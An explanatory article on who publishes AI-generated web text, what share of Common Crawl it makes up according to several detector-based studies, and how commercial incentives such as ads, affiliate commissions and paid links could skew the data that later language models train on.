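# Who publishes AI-generated content online, and how their incentives shape future AI models

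## How can the people who post AI output influence later models?

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the public web. Since late 2022 the web has been filling with text written by language models, so newer models learn partly from the output of older ones. People prompt the models, check the output themselves or with a program, and post some of it online, but much of what the models write is never published. Researchers have begun to ask how these choices affect later models.

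A publisher here is any person, firm or automated account that puts AI output where other people, and the programs that copy the web, can reach it. AI-generated text means text that a language model wrote entirely or mostly, although some studies define it differently. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, also count text that a model only revised. They describe the public web as the largest source of training text, and conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the conventions, style and norms of newer ones. They infer this from the make-up of the web and did not test it on trained models.

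### From a prompt to a training corpus

Suppose a man runs a website about home aquariums and earns a commission when readers buy through his links. He asks a chatbot for an article on why the water in a new tank turns cloudy. The first draft advises waiting, since the cloudiness is usually a bacterial bloom that clears by itself. He rejects that draft and a dull second one, then posts the third, which recommends a clarifying liquid and a better filter. The man is invented, but the later steps in what happens to his article follow documented procedures.

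First the article has to spread, perhaps through a search engine's ranking or a link from a forum. Links bring readers and also guide crawlers, which are programs that move from page to page and save copies. Common Crawl, a foundation that releases a public archive of web pages roughly every month, supplies the raw material for many training datasets. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler saved 2.14 billion pages in two weeks, including 0.7 billion addresses it had never visited before. The crawler cannot save everything, so Common Crawl guides its choices with two measures, which reflect how few links separate a site from all others and how many well-linked sites link to it. An article that nobody links to therefore has a poorer chance of entering the archive, and Common Crawl now publishes a guide that explains this to marketers.

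The archive contains a lot of menus, spam and repetition, so developers clean it in stages before using it in a pretraining corpus, the very large body of text from which a language model first learns to predict words. *GneissWeb* (2025) summarises the recipe for FineWeb, a well-known public corpus. Its makers extract the main text of each page, drop addresses on a blocklist, keep pages that a classifier recognises as English, remove near-duplicates and apply rules about repetition and form. A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages with a high score for educational value, which leaves 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 15 trillion. More recently, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) applied much the same steps to Common Crawl data up to October 2025. Those data include three years in which anyone could post a chatbot's answers.

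The educational score is an example of a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which crawled pages enter the corpus. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the developer collects a small set of documents that seem good, trains a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary crawled pages, scores every page with it and keeps the top fraction. The small set may contain sentences from a language model, and the filter could then favour pages that resemble model output.

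Filters also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three filters they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Roughly 5 to 7 percent of pages, depending on the filter, went from rejected to accepted. The aquarium owner's polished article may have the same advantage, even if the owner doesn't know that the filter exists.

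If his article survives, a new model trains on it. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The procedure doesn't check whether the article is true or why he chose it over the draft that told readers to wait. After training, the model is slightly more likely to follow a question about cloudy water with a recommendation to buy something.

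Developers have reported finding AI output from the web in their training data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained its V3 base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have indirectly acquired knowledge from those models. The paper gives no count and no test of the effect.

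In the 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, which reports on their testing, Anthropic traced an odd behaviour to transcripts that researchers had published. The roughly 150,000 transcripts came from experiments in which a model received fictional instructions, some of them involving an invented chicken company called Jones Foods. The transcripts entered Claude Opus 4's pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of the model then sometimes referred to Jones Foods as if the company had been involved in its training, mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' unusual format or raised animal welfare. Anthropic believes that the number of transcripts and their distinctive format contributed. After some small experiments, it judged a broader influence on the model's behaviour very unlikely. Further training largely but not completely removed these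 references. Anthropic has since begun adding canary strings to the transcripts it releases, which help developers find such text and exclude it. Anthropic's attribution rests on a close match of details rather than a controlled comparison, but the details are so odd that it is hard to think of another source for them.

### The four images of Midjourney

The transcripts show that published output can reach and influence a later model, but they show little about the effect of choosing between outputs. That effect is easier to see with images. On Midjourney, an image generator, a user types a description, receives four images and can ask for a larger version of the one they prefer (*Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images*, 2024). For some years, users did this in public channels on Discord, a chat platform. In *JourneyDB*, Sun, Pan and colleagues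 (2023) used a program that exports chat histories to collect about 4.7 million of these images, each larger than 1024 by 1024 pixels, along with their descriptions.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how users' choices can shape training data with the prompt "butterfly going to the bathroom". Midjourney returned four pictures, the user enlarged one, and only enlarged pictures entered the JourneyDB dataset. Anyone who trains a model on JourneyDB therefore trains it on images that users chose, even though those users only wanted a bigger picture. The dataset leaves out the rejected images, so the new model isn't shown what the chosen ones were compared with.

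Selection, which the research papers call curation, is the choice of which outputs to keep and publish. Whatever a selection process favours is its implicit objective, whether or not anyone intended it. Midjourney's users presumably selected for some mixture of beauty and fidelity to the description, while the aquarium owner selects for commission.

JourneyDB is less tidy than the example, with about 1.7 million distinct prompts for its 4.7 million images. This suggests that people often ran a prompt again or enlarged more than one result. Its makers built it to train and test systems that interpret generated images, so its existence does not prove that a later image generator inherited the users' taste. Ferbach and colleagues also think JourneyDB is likely to be biased towards the taste of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They did not measure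 this, but point to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a similar collection in which most of the people selecting images came from such societies, according to its documentation.

### Selection and model collapse

Public concern about AI text in training data has mostly been about a different effect, model collapse, which is a loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the term famous. The main mechanism requires no human choice. If one page in a million discusses a rare fish disease, and a new model trains on half a million pages of the previous model's output, quite possibly none of those pages will mention the disease. The new model then can't learn about it, and neither can its successors if they train only on its output. Rare material is lost by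 chance in this way in each generation, and imperfect models and training procedures add other errors.

Shumailov and colleagues also tried this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, training each generation on text produced by the previous one. Later generations predicted the original human text less well and began to produce passages that the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was minor. The text was generated with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favours ordinary text from the start. The experiment therefore involved some selection, but the argument about lost samples does not depend on it.

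Later work has made catastrophic model collapse look less likely. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. Many prominent papers assume that developers discard all earlier data after each round of training, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic. They argue that developers can readily avoid several of the worst scenarios, but they still consider the loss of rare material a serious concern.

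One mathematical example in their paper helps to separate the two effects. A researcher fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats the process. The curve narrows, and its centre drifts away from the true value. This drift is a random walk, so a second run may drift the opposite way. Selection gives the drift a direction: if someone discards the lower half of the sample each time, the centre moves upwards in run after run. Ferbach and colleagues studied an idealised loop in which models produce output, people publish some of it, and later models train on what was published. They proved that selection in this loop raises the average of whatever the selectors favour, even when every round includes human data.

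Selection can be confused with model collapse because it can also reduce variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses "collapse" for a model that narrows to what a single fixed preference rewards, and proves that several different preferences can preserve diversity under certain conditions. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the closed technical loop studied in the collapse literature from an open social loop, in which people or institutions select machine text before it persists. Ten thousand fluent and varied articles about aquariums that each end by recommending a purchase would show little sign of collapse, so a developer who checked only for lost variety would probably accept them.

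### What a publisher chooses

A publisher selects three things: the topic and prompt, the output to keep, and the number of copies to post.

The topic and prompt determine which outputs people can choose from. The aquarium owner commissions articles about problems that a product might solve, and has no reason to commission one about a fish that needs no products. A prompt can also set the conclusion in advance, for example by asking for a favourable review. The choice of topic and prompt is easy to overlook, partly because Ferbach and colleagues' mathematical model starts later, with a handful of finished outputs.

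When Midjourney returns four images, the user's choice to keep one and discard the others is visible. With text, this choice usually leaves no public trace, because no chat channel records the drafts a publisher discarded. A program could also make the choice, for example by trying several headlines and keeping whichever draws the most clicks. Some publishers don't choose among outputs at all. A content farm, which mass-produces pages to earn money from visits, may post whatever the model returns without anyone reading it. It still affects what AI text ends up online through the topics it picks and the amount it posts.

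A poster's choice has more influence when more copies of the text remain in the training data, because each copy adjusts the model again. Developers therefore remove duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl, began with 184.9 billion documents and had 41.4 billion left after exact copies were deleted. Many of those copies were presumably the same page saved in different months. But an exact-match test misses a page in which one word has changed. FineWeb uses a broader test that catches near-duplicates, but only within a single crawl, so a similar page from another month can remain. A chatbot can also reword one article a thousand times for very little money, and the copies that influence training are probably rewordings of this kind.

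### What the evidence has to settle

None of this shows that publishers are steering current models. Whether they are depends on how much of the web language models have written, and whether that text is on pages that crawlers copy. It also depends on who posts the text and what they gain from it, such as visits, sales, followers or influence over AI systems. Publishers' effects on models may cancel out if they want many different things, but not if they all want clicks. Finally, it depends on whether search engines and quality filters remove the slanted text or favor it.

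It is harder to determine whether a model trained on such text, at the scale and in the mixtures developers use, takes on the preferences of the people who chose what to post. Theorems about simplified training loops indicate what effects to look for, but only measurements on trained models can establish that those effects occur. If they do, it is unclear whether developers could detect and correct the skew, since they see the published text but not the discarded drafts.

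## How much of the web is AI-generated, and where is it?

Visokay and colleagues estimate from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24 percent of the pages in Common Crawl in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised. Other estimates range from 10 percent to about half. The estimates differ mainly because some researchers counted every page in an archive, others counted only new pages, and one team counted whole sites. All of the studies rely on AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text, and the detectors' mistakes account for the rest of the difference.

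### How detector errors distort an estimate

Detectors miss some AI writing and wrongly flag some human writing. These false positives distort results most when AI text is rare, as an example in *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) shows. Suppose that 5 percent of websites are AI-written, and that a detector catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of human sites. Out of 10,000 sites, it would flag all 500 AI-written sites and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about one flagged site in six would be human. If a quarter of the sites were AI-written, the same detector would flag 2,500 sites correctly and 75 wrongly, so only about one flagged site in 34 would be human.

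Researchers who know a detector's error rates can work back to the true share. Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Visokay and colleagues built a larger statistical model on this relation. They ran open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs, on every page in their sample. To measure *f*, they used 30 crawls from before 2022, when hardly anyone was posting AI text, so nearly every flag had to be an error. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages in those crawls. To measure *s*, they used collections of text known to come from language models. The detector caught 72 percent of the text in one large English collection.

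With these two rates, the share of pages flagged is too high an estimate when AI text is rare and too low when it is common. If the detector flagged 8 percent of the pages in a crawl, about 5 percent would be AI-generated, and if it flagged 20 percent, about 23 percent would be.

Open Pangram's error rates vary too much between kinds of page for one pair of rates to cover the whole web. It flagged 28.5 percent of the pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, over six times its rate on English-only pages. The model therefore varies the false-positive rate by a page's language, length, domain type and position in the web's network of links. It also lets the detector's error rates change once after 2021.

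The estimate for August 2026 is 23.6 percent, with a 95 percent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent. The real uncertainty is wider. When the researchers allowed no shift in the error rates, the estimate rose to 27.7 percent, though that version fitted the data much worse. When they varied other settings, it stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. They also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text, and it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that open Pangram flagged, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector.

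### All pages, new pages and whole sites

Visokay and colleagues drew pages in every language from 71 Common Crawl crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on shorter passages. About 58 percent of the saved pages met this minimum.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls and found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of the pages from July 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the 24 percent estimate because both teams used Common Crawl and open Pangram. The gap is even wider for English-only pages, for which Visokay and colleagues' estimate is 32.8 percent.

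Part of the gap comes from pages with little prose. The Pew methodology mentions no minimum length, so menus and near-empty pages probably increase the number of pages counted without adding AI text. The two teams also set the detector differently. At the setting Bestvater and colleagues chose, it flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests it also caught less of the AI text in later pages.

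They did not correct for errors, but doing so would not close the gap by itself. If their setting caught 72 percent of AI pages, the formula above would raise the estimate only from 10 percent to about 13. Visokay and colleagues estimate that open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages if they counted every page and skipped the step that isolates the main text. They say this range brackets the Pew figure, but all of it is above 10 percent. Some of the difference remains unexplained.

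Both figures describe archives that include many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among pages dated after the release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35 percent. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a machine-readable date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset. News articles and blog posts are presumably more likely to have a date than a local business's home page.

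Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also arrived at about 35 percent in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, using a different method. They aimed to sample 10,000 addresses for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 from the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. Each address had to be new to the archive that month, and they took no more than one from any site. They then ran a commercial version of Pangram on the longest paragraph of each English page, if it had at least 100 words.

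By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35 percent of these pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The researchers did not correct this share for errors. The match with the Pew figure is weaker support than it looks, because the 35 percent describes pages that were new around mid-2025, while the Pew figure averages over everything dated since late 2022.

The highest estimate, 49.9 percent of English articles in the first quarter of 2026, comes from Graphite, a firm that helps companies attract visitors from search engines. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Three commercial detectors judged whether each article was mostly AI-generated, and Graphite averaged their results. All three detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of the articles from before ChatGPT,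 so false positives cannot explain much of the estimate. It is probably high largely because Graphite counted only articles and list-style posts, which a chatbot can produce in seconds, and left out pages such as shop pages, forums and home pages.

He and Govindan measured how many sites, rather than pages, consist mostly of AI text. They drew about 1.3 million sites from Common Crawl's archives for January 2020 to July 2026. They kept only English pages with enough continuous prose, discarded pages that mostly repeated text from elsewhere on the same site, and then dropped any site with fewer than 15 pages left. This left 117,069 sites, about one in eleven, so the results describe sites with a lot of English prose.

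Binoculars scored the pages, and a simple classifier judged each site from the spread of its scores. He and Govindan trained the classifier on sites from 2014, before modern language models, and on copies of such sites in which a model had replaced the main text. Judging a site from many pages works better because a detector's mistakes on single pages matter less. With one page per site, the method wrongly flagged 0.70 percent of human sites and missed 15.2 percent of AI sites. With 15 pages, the rates fell to 0.12 and 1.5 percent. If 5 percent of sites were AI-written, as in the earlier example, only about one in 45 sites flagged at these lower rates would be human. The method still wrongly flagged a human site that hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to mistake text that language models have memorised for AI-written text.

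Of all the sites, 7.3 percent were mostly AI-written. He and Govindan dated each site by its earliest archived page and found a far higher share among newer sites. The share rose from 2.0 percent for sites that first appeared in late 2022 to 25.0 percent for those from early 2025, and was 20.9 percent for those from early 2026. The early 2026 group contains only 2,839 sites. All these figures are lower bounds because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. Among 18,169 sites that Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025, the share was 13.6 percent.

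AI text also appears on older sites. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14.0 percent of them, the later pages scored as clearly more machine-like than the earlier ones. When they shuffled the page dates at random, only about 1 percent of sites showed the same pattern.

| Study | What the researchers counted | What they counted as AI | Treatment of detector errors | Latest figure |
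|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters, any language | Generated or edited | Corrected for false positives and misses | 23.6% (August 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | Written or substantially edited | No correction | 10% (July 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, one per site | Generated or assisted | No correction | About 35% (mid-2025) |
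| Graphite | English articles, by date of publication | Mostly AI | Average of three detectors | 49.9% (early 2026) |
| He and Govindan | English sites with at least 15 pages of prose | Site mostly AI-written | 15 pages per site | 20.9% of the newest sites; 7.3% of all |

The AI-generated share of all pages is the relevant starting point for a developer who trains on a whole Common Crawl snapshot. A developer who adds only recent pages to an older corpus should expect a higher share of those pages to be AI-generated, before any filtering.

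### Has the growth stopped?

Graphite reports that AI's share of new articles reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two, then stayed near 50 percent from early 2025 to early 2026. Visokay and colleagues instead found that growth sped up. They estimate that the AI share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

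The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Graphite measured the AI share among articles published in each quarter, while Visokay and colleagues measured it in an archive that also holds old pages. If an archive starts with no AI text and replaces a fifth of its pages every year, and half of the new pages are AI-written, its AI share would be 10 percent after one year, 18 percent after two and about 24 percent after three. The archive's AI share rises each year even though the share among new pages stays the same.

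But the yearly gains in this example shrink, from 10 points to 8 to about 6, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that the gains grew. The slow start explains only a little of this difference. If an archive replaces its pages at a steady rate, its AI share grows at a rate proportional to the gap between the AI share of new pages and that of the archive. By a rough calculation from the two studies' figures, this gap was about 30 points in the earlier period and 33 in the later one. Growth should therefore have sped up by about a tenth, but in the estimates it sped up by about three-quarters.

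Something else must account for the rest. AI text may have kept spreading on the kinds of pages Graphite left out, such as product descriptions and small-business sites. People may also be using models to revise existing pages, and Visokay and colleagues include those pages in their count. Growth in other languages is a weaker explanation, since growth on English-only pages also sped up, from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

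The acceleration could also come partly from the detector. Every crawl after 2021 may contain AI text, so researchers no longer have clean pages on which to measure false positives. If people have begun to write more like chatbots, for example, a detector will flag more human pages, which will look like growth in AI text. In a small pilot, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift freely from crawl to crawl. This version fitted the data about equally well, but it put the final AI share anywhere from 9 to 22 percent and showed a decline towards the end. They rejected it because a freely drifting rate absorbs any real increase, and they acknowledge that their final figure depends on assuming a single shift.

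The uncorrected Pew data show a similar acceleration. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 3.8 percent of .com pages in the first half of 2024, 5.5 percent a year later and 9.4 percent in the first half of 2026. This is only partial confirmation because both studies used the same detector, so any drift in its errors would affect both.

The plateau Graphite reported could appear if publishers moved to models or editing habits that detectors miss. Graphite's detectors missed fewer than 5 percent of test articles from three recent models, but Graphite generated all of these articles in the same way and did not test articles that a person had edited afterwards. Graphite hypothesizes that the plateau occurred because publishers found that AI articles do badly in search results. Together, the studies are good evidence that the AI share of all pages is still rising, and weaker evidence that the rise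 has sped up.

### Which parts of the web contain the most

AI text is far more common on commercial domains than on university and government domains. Both studies that compared domain types found the same order, though their estimates of how common AI text is differed widely.

| Domain type | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
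| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The figures for .gov are the least certain. Bestvater and colleagues had 669 .gov pages in the first half of 2026, so 0.8 percent is about five pages. False positives also matter more where AI text is rare. In Visokay and colleagues' sample, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of English .gov pages from before 2022. If 5.8 percent of .gov pages now contain AI text and that error rate still holds, more than a third of the .gov pages it flags were written by humans.

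However, the gap between .com and .gov is too wide to be an artefact of such errors. It also narrowed only from 23.6 to 18.9 points when Visokay and colleagues gave every domain type the same mix of languages, page lengths and link positions, so those differences don't explain most of it.

They also compared sites by PageRank, a measure that Google's founders developed in the 1990s. PageRank scores a site by how many sites link to it, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves widely linked to. The score can be read as the share of time someone clicking links at random would spend on that site.

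Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by this score. In the most linked tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text in August 2026. The share was higher in each lower tier, reaching 27.5 percent in the least linked. The two lowest tiers contain 99 percent of all domains, including a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The invented aquarium shop would probably belong there too. These two tiers account for 79 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021, partly because they contain 70 percent of the pages. The share of pages with AI text also rose more in these tiers, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 in the others.

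Raw detector output would have understated this difference, because Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9 percent of pre-2022 English pages in the top tier and only 2.7 percent in the lowest. The web as a whole may contain more AI text than Common Crawl's archive, since the crawler favours well-linked sites and AI text is most common on sites with fewer links to them. The crawler also can't reach pages behind a login or inside an app, and misses much of social media.

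Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2 percent of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, about twice the 15.2 percent for pages under 150 words. Their model assumes that detectors catch the same share of AI text at every length, but detectors do worse on short text, so the true gap may be smaller. If most of the gap is real, AI text makes up a larger share of the archive's words, which language models train on, than of its pages.

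The AI-generated share is highest for pages only in English. In August 2026 it was 32.8 percent for these pages, 20.2 percent for pages that combine English with another language, and 17.0 percent for pages with no English. In February 2023 the shares for English-only pages and pages with no English were less than one percentage point apart.

The figure for non-English pages is much less reliable than the others. Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of the non-English AI text that Visokay and colleagues used for calibration. That text covers just a few languages and comes from language models of about 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages in their sample are in languages for which they had no test data. Across the versions of their statistical model that allowed for a shift in the detector's errors and for growth over time, the estimated AI share for non-English pages ranged from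 13.3 to 18.4 percent, while the English share barely changed. The English share was well above the non-English share in every version, but the size of the gap depends on how much AI text the detector misses in other languages.

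## Who runs websites filled with AI text, and what pays them?

AI text is most common on commercial sites that few other sites link to. To find out who runs AI-text sites and how they make money, He and Govindan compared 10,070 sites that consist mostly of AI text with 13,851 others. Both groups came from Common Crawl and Bing search results. Programs checked up to three live pages per site for ads and affiliate links, which earn the owner a commission when a reader buys something. A language model read up to five saved pages per site and judged each site's main purpose.

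He and Govindan counted a site as having a clear financial incentive if it sold goods or services, existed mainly to attract search traffic or commissions, or ran ads. Among the sites from Common Crawl, 79.6 percent of the mostly AI-written ones had such an incentive, compared with 59.9 percent of the others. Among the sites found through Bing, the two shares were similar, perhaps because all the searches were how-to questions.

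| Main purpose of the site | Share of mostly AI-written sites | Share of other sites | AI-written sites with subscription or donation links | Other sites with such links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service business | 35.5% | 29.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Editorial (articles for readers) | 29.1% | 23.0% | 4.9% | 13.3% |
| Online shop | 14.2% | 9.7% | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| Affiliate | 9.8% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
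| Software service | 3.4% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Personal or organisational | 2.3% | 20.3% | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| Other | 5.7% | 8.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |

Personal and organisational sites make up a fifth of the ordinary sites but hardly any of the mostly AI-written ones. This probably explains most of the difference in financial incentives between the two groups. If these sites are excluded, service businesses make up 36 percent of both groups, and most other types also have similar shares. Owners with something to sell therefore seem to fill sites with AI text at broadly similar rates whatever their trade, while people who write about themselves or their organisation seldom do. He and Govindan suggest that these people don't want to risk their reputation or have no reason to publish more.

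The comparison misses many owners who use the newest models. He and Govindan generated 67 sites in September 2026 with the AI tool from Wix, a website-building company, and their method detected none of them. If many small firms use such tools, the true number of AI-written business sites is higher.

He and Govindan did not measure what a false page costs its owner, but the way an owner earns money gives a fair idea.

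### Businesses looking for customers

Service businesses own the largest group, 3,578 of the 10,070 sites. They include plumbers, heating contractors, mental health clinics and firms that repair water damage. Businesses in emerging markets are also common, with addresses in the United Arab Emirates, Pakistan and the Philippines.

Suppose a plumbing firm asks a chatbot for forty articles, each answering a question a homeowner might type into a search engine. Someone whose water heater is leaking finds the article on leaks, which ends with the firm's phone number and a form for booking a visit. A few readers book, and the firm earns its money from those repairs rather than from the article itself.

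Each new article gives customers another way to find the firm. A single repair may bring in several hundred dollars, so an article that attracts one customer a year repays the few cents it cost to generate. If the article is wrong, a customer who followed it may complain, leave a bad review or sue, and a clinic could also have to answer to its regulator. But most readers live too far away to become customers, and the firm will probably never hear what happened to them. The firm therefore has much less reason to check the advice in its articles than to get its prices and opening hours right.

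### Advertising that pays by the visit

Display advertising pays websites for showing ads, even if no one buys anything. When someone opens a page, its code requests an ad from an exchange. Advertisers' software bids for the space within a fraction of a second, and the winning ad appears. The advertiser pays for the impression, which is one display of one ad. Intermediaries keep part of the money and the publisher gets the rest.

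In the advertising industry, "AI slop" means low-value, mass-produced AI content that exists mainly to earn ad revenue. An analysis by TAG (2026), an industry body that fights digital ad fraud, and the Association of National Advertisers found that AI slop received between 1.3 and 2.4 percent of the money advertisers spent through automated auctions on the open web in the first quarter of 2026. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, one part of the analysis covered 4.45 billion impressions that cost $14.84 million, or about $3.33 per thousand.

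At that price, a page with three ads brings in about one cent per visit. An article that cost five cents to generate would pay for itself after five visits, or ten if intermediaries kept half the money. A small publisher may get lower prices, but even at a tenth of the income, the article would need only 50 to 100 visits to cover its cost.

Advertisers also pay no less for slop. PPC Land reports prices of $7.08 for slop and $6.15 for clean pages, using the study's own price measure, which gives higher figures than the simple average above. EMARKETER's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising* explains that ads on slop pages do well on the usual quality measures, none of which involves reading the article. More of the ads appear where a person could see them, fewer of the visits come from bots, and rating systems often class the pages as premium.

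Each additional page gives an ad-funded publisher another chance to attract a visitor. If the page is wrong, the publisher loses almost nothing, because a visitor who notices the mistake and leaves has already seen the ads. The publisher's main risk is that a search engine or advertising platform will cut off the whole site.

Requests for ads on AI slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, according to DoubleVerify, a firm that checks where ads appear. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), which reports the firm's data, also says there were more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter as a year earlier. Traffic to them quadrupled, so the average site drew fewer visits. Flynn and Fischer link the problem partly to competition over what chatbots recommend.

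A request is only an offer of ad space, so these figures do not show how much money publishers earned. Another firm, DeepSee, counted a smaller increase in sites, from 96,791 AI slop domains in May 2025 to 221,194 about a year later, according to Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites*. Both firms help advertisers avoid bad sites, and their counts may have risen partly because the firms got better at finding such sites. Both found an increase, but the fivefold figure depends on how DoubleVerify defines and detects slop.

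Owners of AI-written sites also make little effort to bring readers back. He and Govindan found links to subscriptions, donations and newsletters on 3.1 percent of the mostly AI-written sites and 8.6 percent of the others. Tools for building a regular audience, such as Substack and Mailchimp, appeared on 2.3 and 7.1 percent, respectively. Both differences held for every type of site, so the large number of sites for plumbers and shops does not explain them.

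The choice of advertising company fits the same pattern. Google's AdSense, which is open to small publishers, appeared on 16.9 percent of the AI-written sites and 12.1 percent of the others. Ezoic, another entry-level service, appeared on 2.4 percent of the AI-written sites and 0.9 percent of the others. Four more demanding or sophisticated services, including Mediavine and Raptive, appeared on 3.7 percent of the AI-written sites and 6.3 percent of the others.

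He and Govindan conclude that these owners tend to make money from single visits. The sites' age could also explain part of the difference, because AI-written sites are newer on average and have had less time to build an audience or qualify for a selective advertising service. The comparison adjusts for type of site but not for age. Still, an owner who planned to attract regular readers would probably add a newsletter form early, and very few have.

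### Commissions and links for sale

Affiliate sites, such as the invented aquarium site, make up about a tenth of the mostly AI-written group. The owner joins a shop's affiliate scheme and receives a tag, a short code that identifies him, which he adds to every link to the shop. When a reader clicks a link and buys the water clarifier, the shop reads the tag and pays him a share of the price.

Each new product article gives the site's owner another chance to earn a commission. He earns it even if the product is useless to the buyer, though many shops cancel the commission on returned products. He therefore has some reason to avoid products that people send back, but little reason to tell readers that they may not need the product.

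Other publishers earn money from pages that almost nobody reads. A company can rise in search results if many sites link to it. The company pays a broker to find sites willing to carry the link, and the sites' owners receive a fee. A page with nothing but paid links would look suspicious, so the owners surround the links with ordinary articles.

He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical sites that appear to work this way. The sites run the same unusual software and contain generic articles on subjects such as jewellery, science and lifestyle. None carries ads or affiliate links, but all link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to improve their search ranking. Each new article gives the owner of such a site another place to put links. A mistake in the article harms the owner only if it helps a search engine recognise the scheme, because the paying customer does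 not care what the article says.

This kind of hidden income may partly explain why He and Govindan could detect no ads or affiliate links on 1,506 of the mostly AI-written editorial sites, about half of the total. Many of these sites look like hobby projects, with articles about pet birds, crystals or board-game rules. But the gemstone site Stongle, one of their examples of a blog without clear income, is also one of the 32 sites that link to SAPE's customers.

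Other owners may be experimenting or plan to add ads once visitors arrive. One photography site seems to be a demo of a design that a software company sells, and some sites look abandoned. The programs could also have missed ads on pages they did not fetch, or ads that load only after a visitor accepts cookies. A real hobbyist gains little from another page except the pleasure of publishing it, and has only a small reputation to lose.

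### Owners with many sites

A site that shows AdSense ads has a publisher ID in its code, which Google uses to pay the right account holder. Sites with the same ID therefore earn money for the same person or firm. Among sites with an AdSense ID, 17.3 percent of the mostly AI-written ones shared it with another site in the study, compared with 8.8 percent of the others. The true shares are probably higher, because the study could detect a shared ID only if at least two of the owner's sites were in the sample. Some owners also run sites without much AI text, which appeared in 24 of the 85 groups of sites that shared an ID or affiliate tag.

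The largest group has 18 sites, each on a narrow subject such as eggs. Every site credits all its articles to one invented author, with an AI-generated portrait and a vague biography. The group has over 290,000 posts in total, ranging from 8,358 on the smallest site to 26,316 on the largest. If each post attracted ten visits a month and each visit earned one cent, the group would bring in about $29,000 a month before intermediaries took their share.

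Service businesses own the most sites, but large content farms may produce more of the text that could reach language models. If a typical business site had fifty articles, the 3,578 business sites in the study would have about 179,000 in total, far fewer than those 18 sites have. The content farms' lead is probably smaller in a pretraining corpus than on the web, because crawlers miss some pages and developers remove near-copies.

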